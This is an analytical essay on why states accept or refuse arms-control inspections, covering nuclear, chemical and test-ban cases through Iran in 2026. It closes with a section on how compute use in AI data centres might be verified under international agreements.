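A rough calculation shows why science could not settle the matter. Suppose a country has 70 unexplained tremors a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three visits would have about a 4 per cent chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 10 per cent chance. Real inspectors would choose better, but how much better depended on disputed evidence. For instance, a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban stressed that this was possible, while supporters pointed out how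 hard it would be and the consequences of being caught.

The negotiators never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

The episode supports part of Coe and Vaynman's argument, because the two governments banned the tests they could detect from outside and failed to ban those that required visits to detect. But the United States probably wouldn't have learned much more about Soviet defences from four more visits a year. Daley, following the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, puts more weight on domestic opponents, who can treat any remaining doubt as a reason to reject a treaty. Coe and Vaynman answer that such opponents have power only because of the trade-off. If inspections were harmless, a government could accept as many as the most suspicious senator wanted.

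That is true in principle, but it assumes the senator would be satisfied. A politician who opposes the treaty for other reasons can always ask for more.

### How inspectors came to the missile factories

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 eliminated the American and Soviet land-based missiles that threatened Europe and western Russia. Satellites could not check compliance well enough, because mobile launchers could move the missiles at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal because it saw the inspections as a way to study its weapons.

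As a treaty came closer, American officials began to consider what Soviet inspectors might see under the same rules, including stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. The CIA recommended against any inspections. Critics called the original plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet officers demand to tour a breakfast cereal factory.

One Soviet plant made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had the same first stage and looked much alike from outside. Opening every container would have shown which missile was inside, but it would also have shown the Americans how the SS-25 was built. American engineers, who had begun work on factory monitoring after the first talks failed, designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage through the container and revealed little else.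 They then had to explain the device to Soviet negotiators, who would be relying on their rival's equipment.

In August 1986, the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in Europe. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, objected that visitors would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were. The political leaders outvoted him. They had come to think that the generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence, and that exposing these would embarrass the army but not help the United States win a war. Inspections might also give Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, more control over the Soviet arms industry.

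By 1987 the Soviet and American governments had nearly swapped positions. The head of the Soviet delegation said that his side would let inspectors into missile factories, while the Americans wanted them to stop at the gate. In September, verification was at the top of a list of unresolved issues that President Reagan's advisers brought to him, according to Vaynman. It was still the main obstacle in November, when the United States was trying to exempt some of its own sites from inspection.

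The final treaty provided for short-notice visits, checks on the destruction of missiles and permanent monitoring at one factory gate in each country. Both governments accepted that these measures would miss some violations. Soviet officials kept watching the scanner closely and later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

The scanner significantly changed what inspectors could learn. But much of the Soviet shift came from politicians judging the danger differently, since the army's secrets were the same in 1986 as in 1983. This makes the trade-off harder to measure. A researcher who assumes that inspections were dangerous whenever a state refused them, and safe whenever it accepted them, will never find evidence against the theory. Coe and Vaynman avoid this problem where they have records of what officials thought beforehand, but those records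 are much better for the United States than for the Soviet Union.

### When upheaval makes a deal more likely

The trade-off also doesn't explain why rivals open negotiations. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that today's great powers have little interest in a deal, so the details of verification hardly matter yet. Unlike Cold War leaders after the Cuban missile crisis, their leaders do not see the lack of an agreement as very dangerous. They also fear that looking eager would invite the other side to demand concessions elsewhere, for instance over Ukraine.

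In her 2026 book, Vaynman argues that rivals become less reluctant during political upheaval. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass protests make a country's rivals less sure that its old policy will continue. In her view, this uncertainty encourages agreements in two ways, although most people would expect it to discourage them.

States that trust each other often restrain themselves informally and save the trouble of monitoring. If one of them goes through an upheaval, the other may hedge by putting the arrangement in writing, with light monitoring such as an exchange of reports. Enemies, by contrast, have no agreement because each is nearly certain that the other would cheat. Upheaval makes them less certain, so they may risk a deal, but only with heavy monitoring in case the other side does cheat.

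A hypothetical example shows why enemies need both inspectors and doubt about each other's honesty. A state gains 10 from a deal if its partner is honest and loses 20 if the partner cheats. Inspections lower the state's payoff by 2 and reduce the loss from cheating to 4.

| Chance that the rival is honest | Deal without inspections | Deal with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −17 | −4.6 |
| 50% | −5 | +1 |

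Only the combination of real doubt about the enemy and inspections makes the deal worth having.

Vaynman tested the argument statistically in her 2014 dissertation, an earlier version of the project, using data on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. With other influences held constant, she found that leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely. As she had predicted, their effect on the type of monitoring depended on the two states' earlier relations. The book applies the same approach to pairs of states, using one set of models for whether they signed an agreement and another for how much monitoring they chose. Arms control is so rare, though, that even if the odds doubled, most rivals would have no agreement in most years.

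Her main example of the risky route is the INF Treaty. Gorbachev took power in 1985, but American officials were still arguing in September 1987 about whether he meant to cooperate. Soviet advisers also had questions about Reagan, whose popularity had fallen and whose party had lost the 1986 elections. Egypt and Israel also took a risk when they made peace in 1979, after food riots in Egypt and a change of government in Israel.

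India and Pakistan are her example of hedging. They signed the Lahore Declaration in 1999, after relations had improved modestly and both countries had changed leaders. They were fighting at Kargil within months, so they probably had little trust in each other when they signed.

The argument's weak point is that upheaval sometimes brings in a leader who wants a deal. Gorbachev's offers could have produced the INF Treaty even if nobody in Washington had been uncertain about him. Vaynman replies that outsiders are usually bad at judging new leaders at the time, and the Miami meeting supports this. Comparing upheavals that brought reformers to power with those that did not would help, because agreements should become more likely after both if uncertainty itself matters.

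### Scoring the agreements

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored 31 arms control agreements from a database at Uppsala University on how much scrutiny states accepted. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines six features, including the number of monitoring methods, how far inspectors can go and whether inspections happen automatically or only on request.

| Agreement | Parties | Score |
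|---|---|---|
| START I | United States and Soviet Union | 58.69 |
| New START | United States and Russia | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | United States and Soviet Union | 53.74 |
| Open Skies | Many states | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Many states | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | Many states | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | Many states | 13.82 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions, the most striking being the convention on biological weapons. Wan and colleagues think politics explains the pattern better than danger does, because the two superpowers had equal reason and ability to demand inspections of each other, whereas agreements among many states tend to be weaker.

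The comparison is flawed because the two-party treaties at the top all cover missiles, which are large and fairly easy to count. Biological weapons would be hard to inspect even under a two-party treaty, because the same equipment is used to make vaccines. The trade-off also applies to biological weapons. According to a history of the Soviet biological weapons programme that Coe and Vaynman cite, the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991 mainly to protect its own biodefence work.

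The scores are rough. Wan and colleagues did the work at a two-day event in April 2026, and they chose the weights, giving the most to the number of methods and the depth of access. Their online tool lets users change the weights and see how the ranking changes. The gap between START I and the biological convention is probably too wide for any sensible weighting to close, but the five-point gap between START I and the INF Treaty means very little.

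A score also reflects a treaty's terms rather than how states carry them out. New START ranks second on the list, although nobody carried out an inspection under it during its last five years in force.

### The end of New START

The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010. It limited long-range nuclear weapons and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases. Inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads. The warheads stayed under covers that hid their design, so inspectors could check the limit without learning much else.

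The two governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States wanted to resume them in August 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused. It complained that Western restrictions on flights and visas kept its inspectors away from American bases while American inspectors could still reach Russian ones. In February 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation altogether. He accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and said it was absurd to expect Russia to let Americans inspect such places.

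Russia complained about reciprocity in 2022 and about security in 2023, and under the model both are reasons to refuse inspections. Either complaint may have been a pretext. Russia was at war with a country that the United States was arming, and suspending the treaty was a way to put pressure on Washington, much as Weisiger describes. But Putin also said that Russia would stay within the treaty's limits. A government that only wanted to punish the United States could have abandoned those too, so Russia probably objected more to the inspections than to the limits.

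The United States responded by withholding its own data and cancelling Russian inspectors' visas. States rarely react like this under human rights treaties. Once one rival closes its bases to inspectors, the other has little reason to keep its own open. Reciprocity can persuade powerful states to accept far more intrusive review than UN human rights committees carry out, but either side can end the inspections for both.

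New START allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021, and it expired in February 2026 without a replacement. For its last three years, each side had to rely on satellites and spies, as under SALT I. Each could count the other's silos and submarines this way, but not the warheads on each missile, so the United States had no direct way to check whether Russia was keeping its promise.

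## Why states without nuclear weapons admit inspectors

The United States and Russia each opened their missile bases to the other's inspectors only while the other did the same. Nearly every other state has agreed to admit nuclear inspectors without any right to send its own to either country. In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities, and most of this work takes place in states without nuclear weapons. A reciprocal exchange between two rivals cannot explain why those states accept inspections.

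### An unequal bargain

The United States and the Soviet Union began drafting the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in the mid-1960s, though Ireland and others had been asking for one since the 1950s, as Gibbons (2021) recounts. Under the treaty, which took effect in 1970, the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their arsenals but must not help anyone else acquire one. All other parties promise never to build nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.

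In return, the treaty recognises these states' right to peaceful nuclear technology. The five nuclear powers also promised to work towards eliminating their arsenals, according to *The Nuclear Club*, but the treaty sets no deadline. Allies of a superpower could count on its protection, so they had less need of a bomb. Many governments probably valued their neighbours' restraint most. Egypt, for example, can't inspect an American missile base, but it is safer if inspectors visit Libya and Iran.

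West German and Japanese companies complained that inspectors might slow down their reactors and pick up trade secrets, while their American competitors would not be inspected. President Lyndon Johnson responded in 1967 by offering to let the IAEA inspect American civilian plants as well. Japan signed the treaty in 1970 but held off ratifying it until 1976, after it had secured terms as good as those of Euratom, the European agency that runs its own inspections.

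### What the inspectors may do

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a government keeps accounts of its nuclear material and sends them to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find, and they leave seals and cameras in place. They want to detect quickly if a "significant quantity" goes missing. This is roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, either 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

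Inspections work for material that the government has declared. In Iraq, inspectors checked the declared material while a secret programme grew. After the Gulf War exposed that programme, the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997, which is meant to give assurance about undeclared activities too (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Additional Protocol*, 2021). Each government decides whether to conclude a protocol based on the model.

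| | Comprehensive agreement | What the Additional Protocol adds |
|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and the facilities that hold it | Uranium mines, fuel research, centrifuge manufacture, trade in specialised equipment |
| Where inspectors go | Agreed points inside declared facilities | Any place on a nuclear site |
| Usual notice | A day to a week | 24 hours, or two if inspectors are already on the site |
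| Suspicious places elsewhere | A "special inspection", normally with the state's agreement | Environmental samples at locations the IAEA chooses |

The IAEA has rarely asked for a special inspection. When it demanded one in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and announced that it was leaving the NPT.

Even under the protocol, inspectors have limited access. A government may shield commercial or military secrets during a visit, and if it can't open a place outside its nuclear sites, it need only make a reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means. But without the protocol, the agency is much less able to detect undeclared activity, according to VERTIC (2011), a research centre on verification. The fuller declarations required by the protocol can also embarrass governments that are not building a bomb. South Korea's protocol took effect in early 2004, and within months its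 government disclosed that scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000.

At the end of 2024, 137 states without nuclear weapons had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force, 47 had only the comprehensive agreement and four had neither, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Nuclear Engineering International reported that 136 had both a year earlier. The state added was Timor-Leste, which has almost nothing to inspect. Many of the 137 are in a similar position, so the protocol requires little of them. Downs and colleagues warned about this kind of shallow commitment, and because of it the count exaggerates how readily governments accept intrusive inspection.

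A better measure is what states with real nuclear industries do. Japan, Canada and Germany have all accepted the protocol. Hibbs (2012), in *The Unspectacular Future of the IAEA Additional Protocol*, identified about half a dozen states with nuclear assets that opposed it and might not change position without new leaders. Algeria signed it in 2018 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). Argentina was not on the IAEA's list.

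### Who joined, and when

Early statistical work on NPT membership, such as Way and Sasikumar's *Leaders and Laggards* (2004), concentrated on security. A state under a superpower's protection can give up the bomb with less risk, while one with a lasting rival has reason to keep the option of building it. Karlas, in *Why and when states adopt commitments on weapons of mass destruction*, objects that superpower ties and rivalries don't satisfactorily explain which states ratified the NPT or the other treaties on such weapons. He adds two factors, a state's support for multilateral institutions and the share of states in its region that have already ratified.

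Alliances are also hard to interpret as evidence, because a superpower can both protect an ally and pressure it. An ally that joins early may have done so because it felt safe or because it had no choice.

In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li studied a related decision, whether to ratify a treaty making one's region a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Among the 109 eligible states, those that expected future conflict with a nuclear power were more likely to ratify. This makes sense because nuclear powers can promise not to use nuclear weapons against a zone's members. States that had been in military conflicts or possessed nuclear resources, and so had more motive or means to build a bomb, were less likely to ratify.

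Scholars disagree about how much American pressure mattered in getting states to join the NPT. Gibbons (2022) argues in *Slow but Successful US Promotion of the NPT* that US diplomacy was decisive when Japan, Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba joined, though she accepts that an explanation based on domestic economic interests fits parts of the Japanese and Egyptian cases. Kaplow (2022) replies in *Membership* that American pressure cannot explain why membership grew when it did. In his view, a government gives up nuclear weapons more readily if it expects others to do the same, so it looks at how many states have joined, how strong verification is and whether anyone punishes violators. Stricter inspection would therefore attract members, because each government also gains a check on its neighbours.

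Kaplow tests this on membership data and on archives from Australia and Switzerland. But a growing membership would also draw in governments that merely disliked standing out, as acculturation predicts. A change of government could also explain why Australia ratified in January 1973, a few weeks after Labor replaced a coalition in which some ministers had wanted to keep the nuclear option open.

The disagreement is partly about whether to explain why states joined or when they joined. If Washington pressed most governments steadily for years, that pressure would explain little of the variation in when they joined, even if few would have joined without it.

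The Additional Protocol is a harder test because it requires more of states. *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, the Arms Control Association's review of Gibbons's book, reports that the United States promoted the protocol successfully in Japan and Indonesia but failed in Egypt. Egypt receives over a billion dollars a year in American military aid, so Washington had leverage, whether or not it was willing to use it. Egyptian officials object to taking on more obligations while Israel stays outside the NPT. This objection fits Kaplow's account better than it fits an explanation based on American pressure.

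### Whether the treaty restrains its members

The selection effect complicates any comparison of NPT members with non-members, because governments that never wanted the bomb had the least reason to stay out. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu used states' decisions on many other treaties to estimate how willing each state was to join treaties, and adjusted for this in their comparison. Members were still less likely to seek nuclear weapons. However, a general willingness to join treaties is different from a private decision about the bomb, and no data set records those decisions.

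Earlier studies had reached varied results, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* examines whether statistics can settle the matter at all. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined the treaty, which leaves few non-members to compare with members in recent decades. Another statistical model, from the Rising Powers Initiative, suggests that the wider non-proliferation regime discourages states from starting weapons programmes but makes states less likely to give up programmes they already have. This may be because only the most determined governments start programmes despite the obstacles.

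### Collusion, sanctions and norms

Coe and Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) examines how the superpowers kept other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed allies had caused trouble for both superpowers, France for the United States and China for the Soviet Union. But a superpower that pressed an ally to stay non-nuclear risked driving it towards the other side. If both pressed, neither could exploit the other's quarrels with its allies. They could not coerce dozens of states at once, however, so they needed a bargain that most would keep voluntarily.

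Coe and Vaynman support this with the negotiating history of the NPT and with data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. An episode from 1977 illustrates the idea. Soviet officials told the US government that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. The United States and its allies pressured the South African government, and no test took place.

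According to Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, the historian Leopoldo Nuti thinks this explanation leaves out too much of the Cold War. He puts more weight on Soviet fear of West German weapons and on the rough nuclear parity that pushed both superpowers to stabilise Europe. These motives are compatible with collusion, but they suggest the two governments might have cooperated even without the trouble over France and China. The superpowers also made exceptions. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan, and Harold Brown, the defence secretary, said of American objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme that Washington would "set that aside for the time being".

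Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of sanctions deters states from starting nuclear weapons programmes, an effect that is missed by looking only at states under sanctions, most of which carry on with their programmes. Suppose that twenty governments are considering a bomb and fifteen of them depend heavily on American trade or protection. The threat of sanctions deters those fifteen. The other five go ahead, the United States imposes sanctions, and one gives up. A study of only the sanctions imposed would find one success in five, although the policy had stopped sixteen programmes out of twenty.

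Using data from 1950 to 2000, Miller found that states dependent on the United States largely stopped starting nuclear weapons programmes after Congress passed laws in the late 1970s that made the threat of sanctions credible. His case studies are South Korea and Taiwan. About ninety states had already joined the NPT by 1975, before most of those laws existed. American officials could apply pressure in other ways, and South Korea ratified the treaty that year while the United States was opposing its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. But sanctions can hardly have mattered much to the dozens of early members that had no nuclear ambitions.

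In *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009), Maria Rost Rublee uses norms to explain nuclear restraint in Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany. She separates leaders who came to believe that nuclear weapons were wrong or useless from those who followed the norm because of how other states would react, much as Goodman and Jinks separate persuasion from acculturation. Before the NPT, many Swedes regarded a bomb as a sensible defence for a neutral country. By 1968, their government had given up the option of building one and signed the treaty.

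Miller's and Rublee's arguments are hard to test against each other because the states that depend most on the United States also have the closest contact with the officials and experts who promote the norm. Miller himself expects these states to be more sensitive to norms that Washington sponsors. Both arguments are mainly about whether states seek weapons, and a government could decide against the bomb for either reason and still not want inspectors.

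### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

For two decades, Argentina and Brazil refused to join the NPT, which both considered discriminatory. Each had a secret uranium enrichment programme under military control. American supply restrictions in the late 1970s slowed their work and made it more expensive, but also gave the two governments a shared grievance.

Argentina and Brazil began to cooperate on nuclear matters in 1980, when generals still ruled both countries. After civilians took over, in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, the presidents started to visit each other's sensitive plants. In 1991, the two governments created a joint agency, ABACC, in which inspectors from each country check the other's facilities. That December, both signed a safeguards agreement with ABACC and the IAEA covering all their nuclear material. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

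Lock-in partly explains why Argentina and Brazil accepted inspections. Both civilian governments wanted control over programmes that their armed forces had run in secret, and foreign inspectors could help them keep it. Lock-in can't explain why the generals had begun to cooperate in 1980. The two countries moved from mutual visits to IAEA safeguards when Presidents Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor were trying to attract foreign credit and technology, so inducement probably contributed to that step. Reciprocity did more for the mutual inspections, since each side learned about the programme that worried it most.

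Neither country has accepted the Additional Protocol. According to Hiroshima for Peace, Brazil objects to turning a voluntary measure into the standard. Brazilian governments have also said that the nuclear powers should disarm further before asking more of others. Brazil also has technology to protect. In 2004, it kept its centrifuges at Resende covered and let inspectors check the pipes and valves around them, and it is developing a nuclear-powered submarine.

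Argentina and Brazil had less reason to sign the protocol after 2011. That year, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export rules, decided that states should have the protocol before buying enrichment or reprocessing technology, but it let a regional inspection arrangement count instead for the time being. ABACC is the only one that fits this description, so the two countries could qualify for the technology without the protocol.

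### Libya gives up its programme

Libya joined the NPT in 1975 and admitted inspectors while secretly buying centrifuge parts and a bomb design from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In March 2003, as the United States was about to invade Iraq, Libyan envoys approached British intelligence about giving up the country's illegal weapons. That October, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. On 19 December, Muammar Qaddafi's government announced that it would dismantle its programmes and admit inspectors.

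In secret talks in 1999, before the invasion that American officials credited for the deal, Libya had offered to discuss its chemical weapons. It had also spent years trying to end the sanctions imposed after the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie. Fear of an attack may have hurried a deal that Qaddafi already wanted for economic reasons. The interception probably mattered too, because it made further denial pointless. Rublee also cites Qaddafi's wish for acceptance abroad, which would be hard to separate from his wish for foreign investment.

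American aircraft flew the most sensitive equipment out of Libya in early 2004, and the country's Additional Protocol took effect in 2006. The United States lifted most of its sanctions over the same period. Libya had been far from producing a weapon, so Qaddafi gave up less than he would have with a working enrichment plant.

The inspections continued after the pressure on Libya ended and after Qaddafi fell. Rebels overthrew him in 2011 with the help of NATO air strikes, and IAEA inspectors were still visiting in March 2023, when they found that drums holding about 2.5 tonnes of uranium concentrate were missing from a storage site. Libyan forces later said they had recovered the drums. Libya had also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, but after Qaddafi's fall the new authorities found chemical shells that his government had never declared.

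### Iran lets inspectors in and shuts them out

Iran has accepted the Additional Protocol twice without ratifying it. After an opposition group exposed a hidden enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to apply the protocol voluntarily from the end of 2003. It stopped in February 2006, when the IAEA's board referred its case to the UN Security Council.

Iran agreed to apply the protocol a second time as part of the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. It limited its enrichment to 3.67 per cent and its stockpile to 300 kg. It also agreed to let inspectors monitor centrifuge production for twenty years and accepted a procedure to settle disputes over access to a suspicious site within 24 days. In January 2016, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed steps, which allowed sanctions to be lifted, according to a timeline by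 ABC 17 News.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran announced a partial withdrawal a year later and stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. The condition for accepting linkage in EU trade preferences, (p − q)(R − A) > C, helps to explain this sequence. Suppose sanctions relief is worth 100 to Iran and trade with countries that ignore the sanctions is worth 40. If Iran expects a 90 per cent chance of relief with inspections and a 10 per cent chance without them, its gain from accepting inspections is (0.9 − 0.1) × (100 − 40) = 48. If a broken promise lowers the chance of relief with inspections to 30 per cent, the gain falls to 12. If Iran puts the burden of inspections at 20, they are worth accepting in the first case but not in the second.

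Iran also came to have more reason to refuse inspectors. On 12 June 2025, it declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, but Israel attacked Iran that day and the visit never happened. The United States later joined the attack. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections might resume, but Iran abandoned the agreement after Britain, France and Germany had triggered the return of UN sanctions.

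The agency has had no access to the key sites since, and attackers hit nuclear facilities again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In its September 2026 report, the IAEA could say only that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). If all of it was at 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Nobody outside Iran can confirm how much is left or where it is. The agency doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is either.

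In its report of 13 November, the IAEA urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards restoring access. At a meeting of the agency's board a week later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr (EconoTimes, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*, 2026). Iran cited security concerns and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible for the disruption was blaming the victim, according to the state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

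Iran's security argument deserves some weight, because a report on where the uranium is could show an attacker where to strike. This is an unusually direct case of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. But uncertainty about the uranium also gives Tehran something to bargain with, and a government that was hiding a weapons programme would make the same argument. As Libnanews points out, the IAEA's inability to verify the stock isn't evidence that Iran has diverted it.

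### Equal duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, applies the same rules to every party. Each party, including the United States and Russia, has to declare its chemical weapons and destroy them under the watch of inspectors from the treaty's organisation, the OPCW. By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile. The convention has 193 parties, far more than have accepted the Additional Protocol.

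Equality may account for some of this, but chemical weapons are also less useful to a modern army than nuclear ones, so governments gave up less. Timing also helped. Negotiators drafted the NPT when two superpowers dominated world politics and the chemical convention when only one did (European Leadership Network, 2024).

The OPCW also inspects ordinary chemical plants, and did so about 240 times a year before the pandemic. The main American chemical industry association helped to design the inspections, tried them out at its members' plants and lobbied the Senate for the convention. Its members wanted to protect their reputation. They would also have lost sales if the United States had stayed out, because the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. The association estimated that up to $600 million in annual sales was at risk. The Senate approved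 ratification in April 1997, five days before the convention took effect.

Challenge inspections let any party demand a visit to any site, but no party is publicly known to have requested one. Some governments might have avoided cheating because they feared such a visit. However, the United States has publicly accused Russia and Iran of violating the convention without demanding an inspection of either. When 45 parties confronted Russia in 2021 over the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, they sent written questions under the convention's milder procedure.

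A state may hesitate to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention because it might have to reveal how it learned about the site, inspectors might arrive after the evidence has gone, and the accused state could demand an inspection in return. The American law that implements the convention also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which the convention does not allow. It is therefore hard to treat acceptance of challenge inspections as evidence that states are willing to open any site to a rival, since most probably expected that nobody would request one.

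### When access outlasts the pressure

Pressure helped persuade both Libya and Iran to admit inspectors, but only Iran later reduced their access. The clearest difference is that Libya gave up its enrichment programme, which left inspectors little to expose. Iran kept its programme under both of its deals, so inspectors continued to see things it wanted to protect, and it could retaliate by reducing their access when the other side broke its promises or attacked. South Africa resembles Libya in this respect. It dismantled its six bombs before joining the NPT in 1991, concluded an Additional Protocol in 2002 and now favours making the protocol universal.

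A selection effect may also be at work. A government that has decided to give up nuclear weapons will both dismantle its programme and tolerate inspectors, so dismantlement may not be what keeps access open. Ratification doesn't seem to be enough to guarantee access. Iran never ratified the protocol, so it could easily stop applying it, but it ratified its comprehensive agreement in 1974 and has still closed its main sites to inspectors.

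Sanctions persuade a government to accept inspections only as long as it believes that doing so will end them. The United States at first kept its side of the bargain with Libya and lifted the sanctions within about three years, but NATO later helped the rebels who killed Qaddafi. His death can't have reassured any other government considering a similar deal. The United States also left the Iranian deal while the IAEA was still confirming Iran's compliance.

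Argentina and Brazil have not needed outside pressure to keep inspecting each other, because each still has a reason to watch the other. Their inspections have lasted more than thirty years, under governments of left and right. Chemical companies support the Chemical Weapons Convention at home, and their support doesn't depend on foreign threats. Arrangements like these may matter more if the great powers are losing the ability or the will to enforce non-proliferation. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) argues that American policy is already becoming less effective. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that rivalry with China and Russia is eroding the cooperation that supported the non-proliferation system.

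Iran's neighbours will test Kaplow's (2014) argument that states restrain themselves partly according to how well others have complied. Saudi Arabia moved towards fuller inspections in 2024, when it gave up an exemption for states with very little nuclear material, according to the IAEA. But its crown prince said in 2018 that his country would build a bomb if Iran did. If Kaplow is right, the longer Iran's uranium goes uninspected, the harder it will be to persuade Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol, whatever Washington offers in return.

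## What AI verification would require a state to reveal

Nuclear inspectors can weigh a country's uranium and compare the result with the government's records. Inspectors could count AI chips in much the same way, but the count would not show what the chips were doing. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or sort intercepted messages for an intelligence agency. To tell these uses apart, a monitor needs information about what the chips are computing, and that information is often what a government or company most wants to keep secret.

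Daley examines a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run (the computation that creates an AI model) above a set size and open it to monitoring. Neither side would have to stop training. AI companies and data centre operators would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a jointly run secretariat would compare them with other evidence and request access if the two didn't match.

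Even this modest deal depends on Daley's assumption that both governments expect the race to continue and would rather be warned than surprised. A government that expected a small lead to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to announce its runs.

### What a monitor needs to know

The monitor has to check that the two states have described their declared runs accurately and that nobody is carrying out a large run in secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes doing this by accounting for how the chips' time is used.

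Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips. Over 90 days they provide 216 million chip-hours. If the agreement covers any run that uses at least as many chip-hours as 5,000 chips provide in that time, the threshold is 10.8 million chip-hours, or 5 per cent of the total. The monitor must therefore account for more than 95 per cent of the chip-hours. It must also check other data centres, because a state could split one run among several.

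| Evidence | What it tells the monitor | What else it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | The most computing a state could do | How fast it could expand military AI, and which sites to attack in a war |
| Power use | How hard the chips are working | Breakdowns, spare capacity and the timing of big projects |
| Network traffic | Whether chips are working together on one run | How a company connects its chips, and which sites do national security work |
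| Workload records | What the chips computed | Training methods, users' data, intelligence tasks and the model itself |

Daley warns that records that look harmless separately can be revealing when combined. A rival that matched power use with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers might work out when a company would finish its next model. Chip locations are sensitive too. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that armed forces that come to depend on AI chips won't want a rival to know where all the chips are.

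Power meters would disclose less than workload records, but they are weaker evidence. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers a monitor that reruns declared work on its own chips to estimate how much energy it should take. Even with the same model of chip, differences in firmware and cooling leave an error of a few per cent. At two data centres with 100,000 chips each, a 3 per cent error would leave 6,000 chips' worth of work unexplained, enough to hide a run above the threshold. A cheating state could hide more work by choosing number formats that use less energy, and the meter would not show this.

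### Inspectors in the building

Physical inspection needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure no chips are removed. The report comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that believes building powerful AI under current conditions would probably kill everyone. MIRI's *Summary* of the report suggests the visits could follow the model of the START nuclear treaty.

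The inspected state would reveal the location and layout of each site, and anything else inspectors could see there. Harack and colleagues therefore advise governments to start keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment now. For armed forces that refuse to disclose locations, they suggest research into data centres in shipping containers, which a military could move to secret places while sealed instruments kept monitoring the chips.

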